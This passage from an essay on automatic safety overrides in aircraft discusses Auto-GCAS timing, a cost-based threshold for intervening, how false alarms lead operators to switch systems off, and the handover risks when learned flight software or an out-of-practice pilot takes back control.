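Auto-GCAS can wait to take control because the delay removes most of the doubt about whether the pilot needs help. A pilot who is diving ten seconds from impact may be attacking a target or unconscious, but an alert pilot would usually have pulled up by one second before the last safe moment. Few other dangers let a system wait until most of the doubt is gone and still act in time.

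If a system can't wait, it has to act on a probability. Let p be the chance of a crash without intervention, L the cost of that crash, and C the cost of intervening for nothing. Intervening is worthwhile on average when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which means:

p > C / (C + L)

If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a needless intervention, the system should act whenever p exceeds about 0.1%. But of the interventions made right at that threshold, 999 in 1,000 would be needless. An operator would soon switch the system off, and would then have no protection when a crash was imminent. The harm from a needless intervention therefore includes the protection lost when operators give up on the system. Designers can't calculate that loss from physics. They need field data on how many false alarms people tolerate, which the TCAS recordings suggest depends on how much trouble each one causes the crew.

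Longer control creates other problems. A pilot who gets the aircraft back after a few seconds is in roughly the same situation as before, but after ten minutes the fuel, the weather and the other aircraft will all have changed, and a pilot who has been doing something else must understand the new situation before taking over. The Volvo drivers' attention drifted within weeks. Longer control also makes it harder to judge what the system achieved, because there are more points at which a person might have acted differently, as with the King Air that landed itself with two capable pilots on board.

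A brief override may not be enough when learned software is flying. Auto-GCAS pulls up and then returns control to a pilot, who has just had a fright and will probably climb. If it returned control to software that had flown toward the ground because of a faulty sensor or a gap in its training, the software might do the same thing again, and the two systems could alternate until the aircraft ran out of room or fuel. The trouble on the 737 MAX also came from an automatic action that kept repeating. The override could hand the aircraft to a human instead, but that person may not have touched the controls for an hour. Before choosing, designers would need to measure how long a supervising pilot takes to understand the situation again, and do so in ordinary service, when nobody is expecting the handover.
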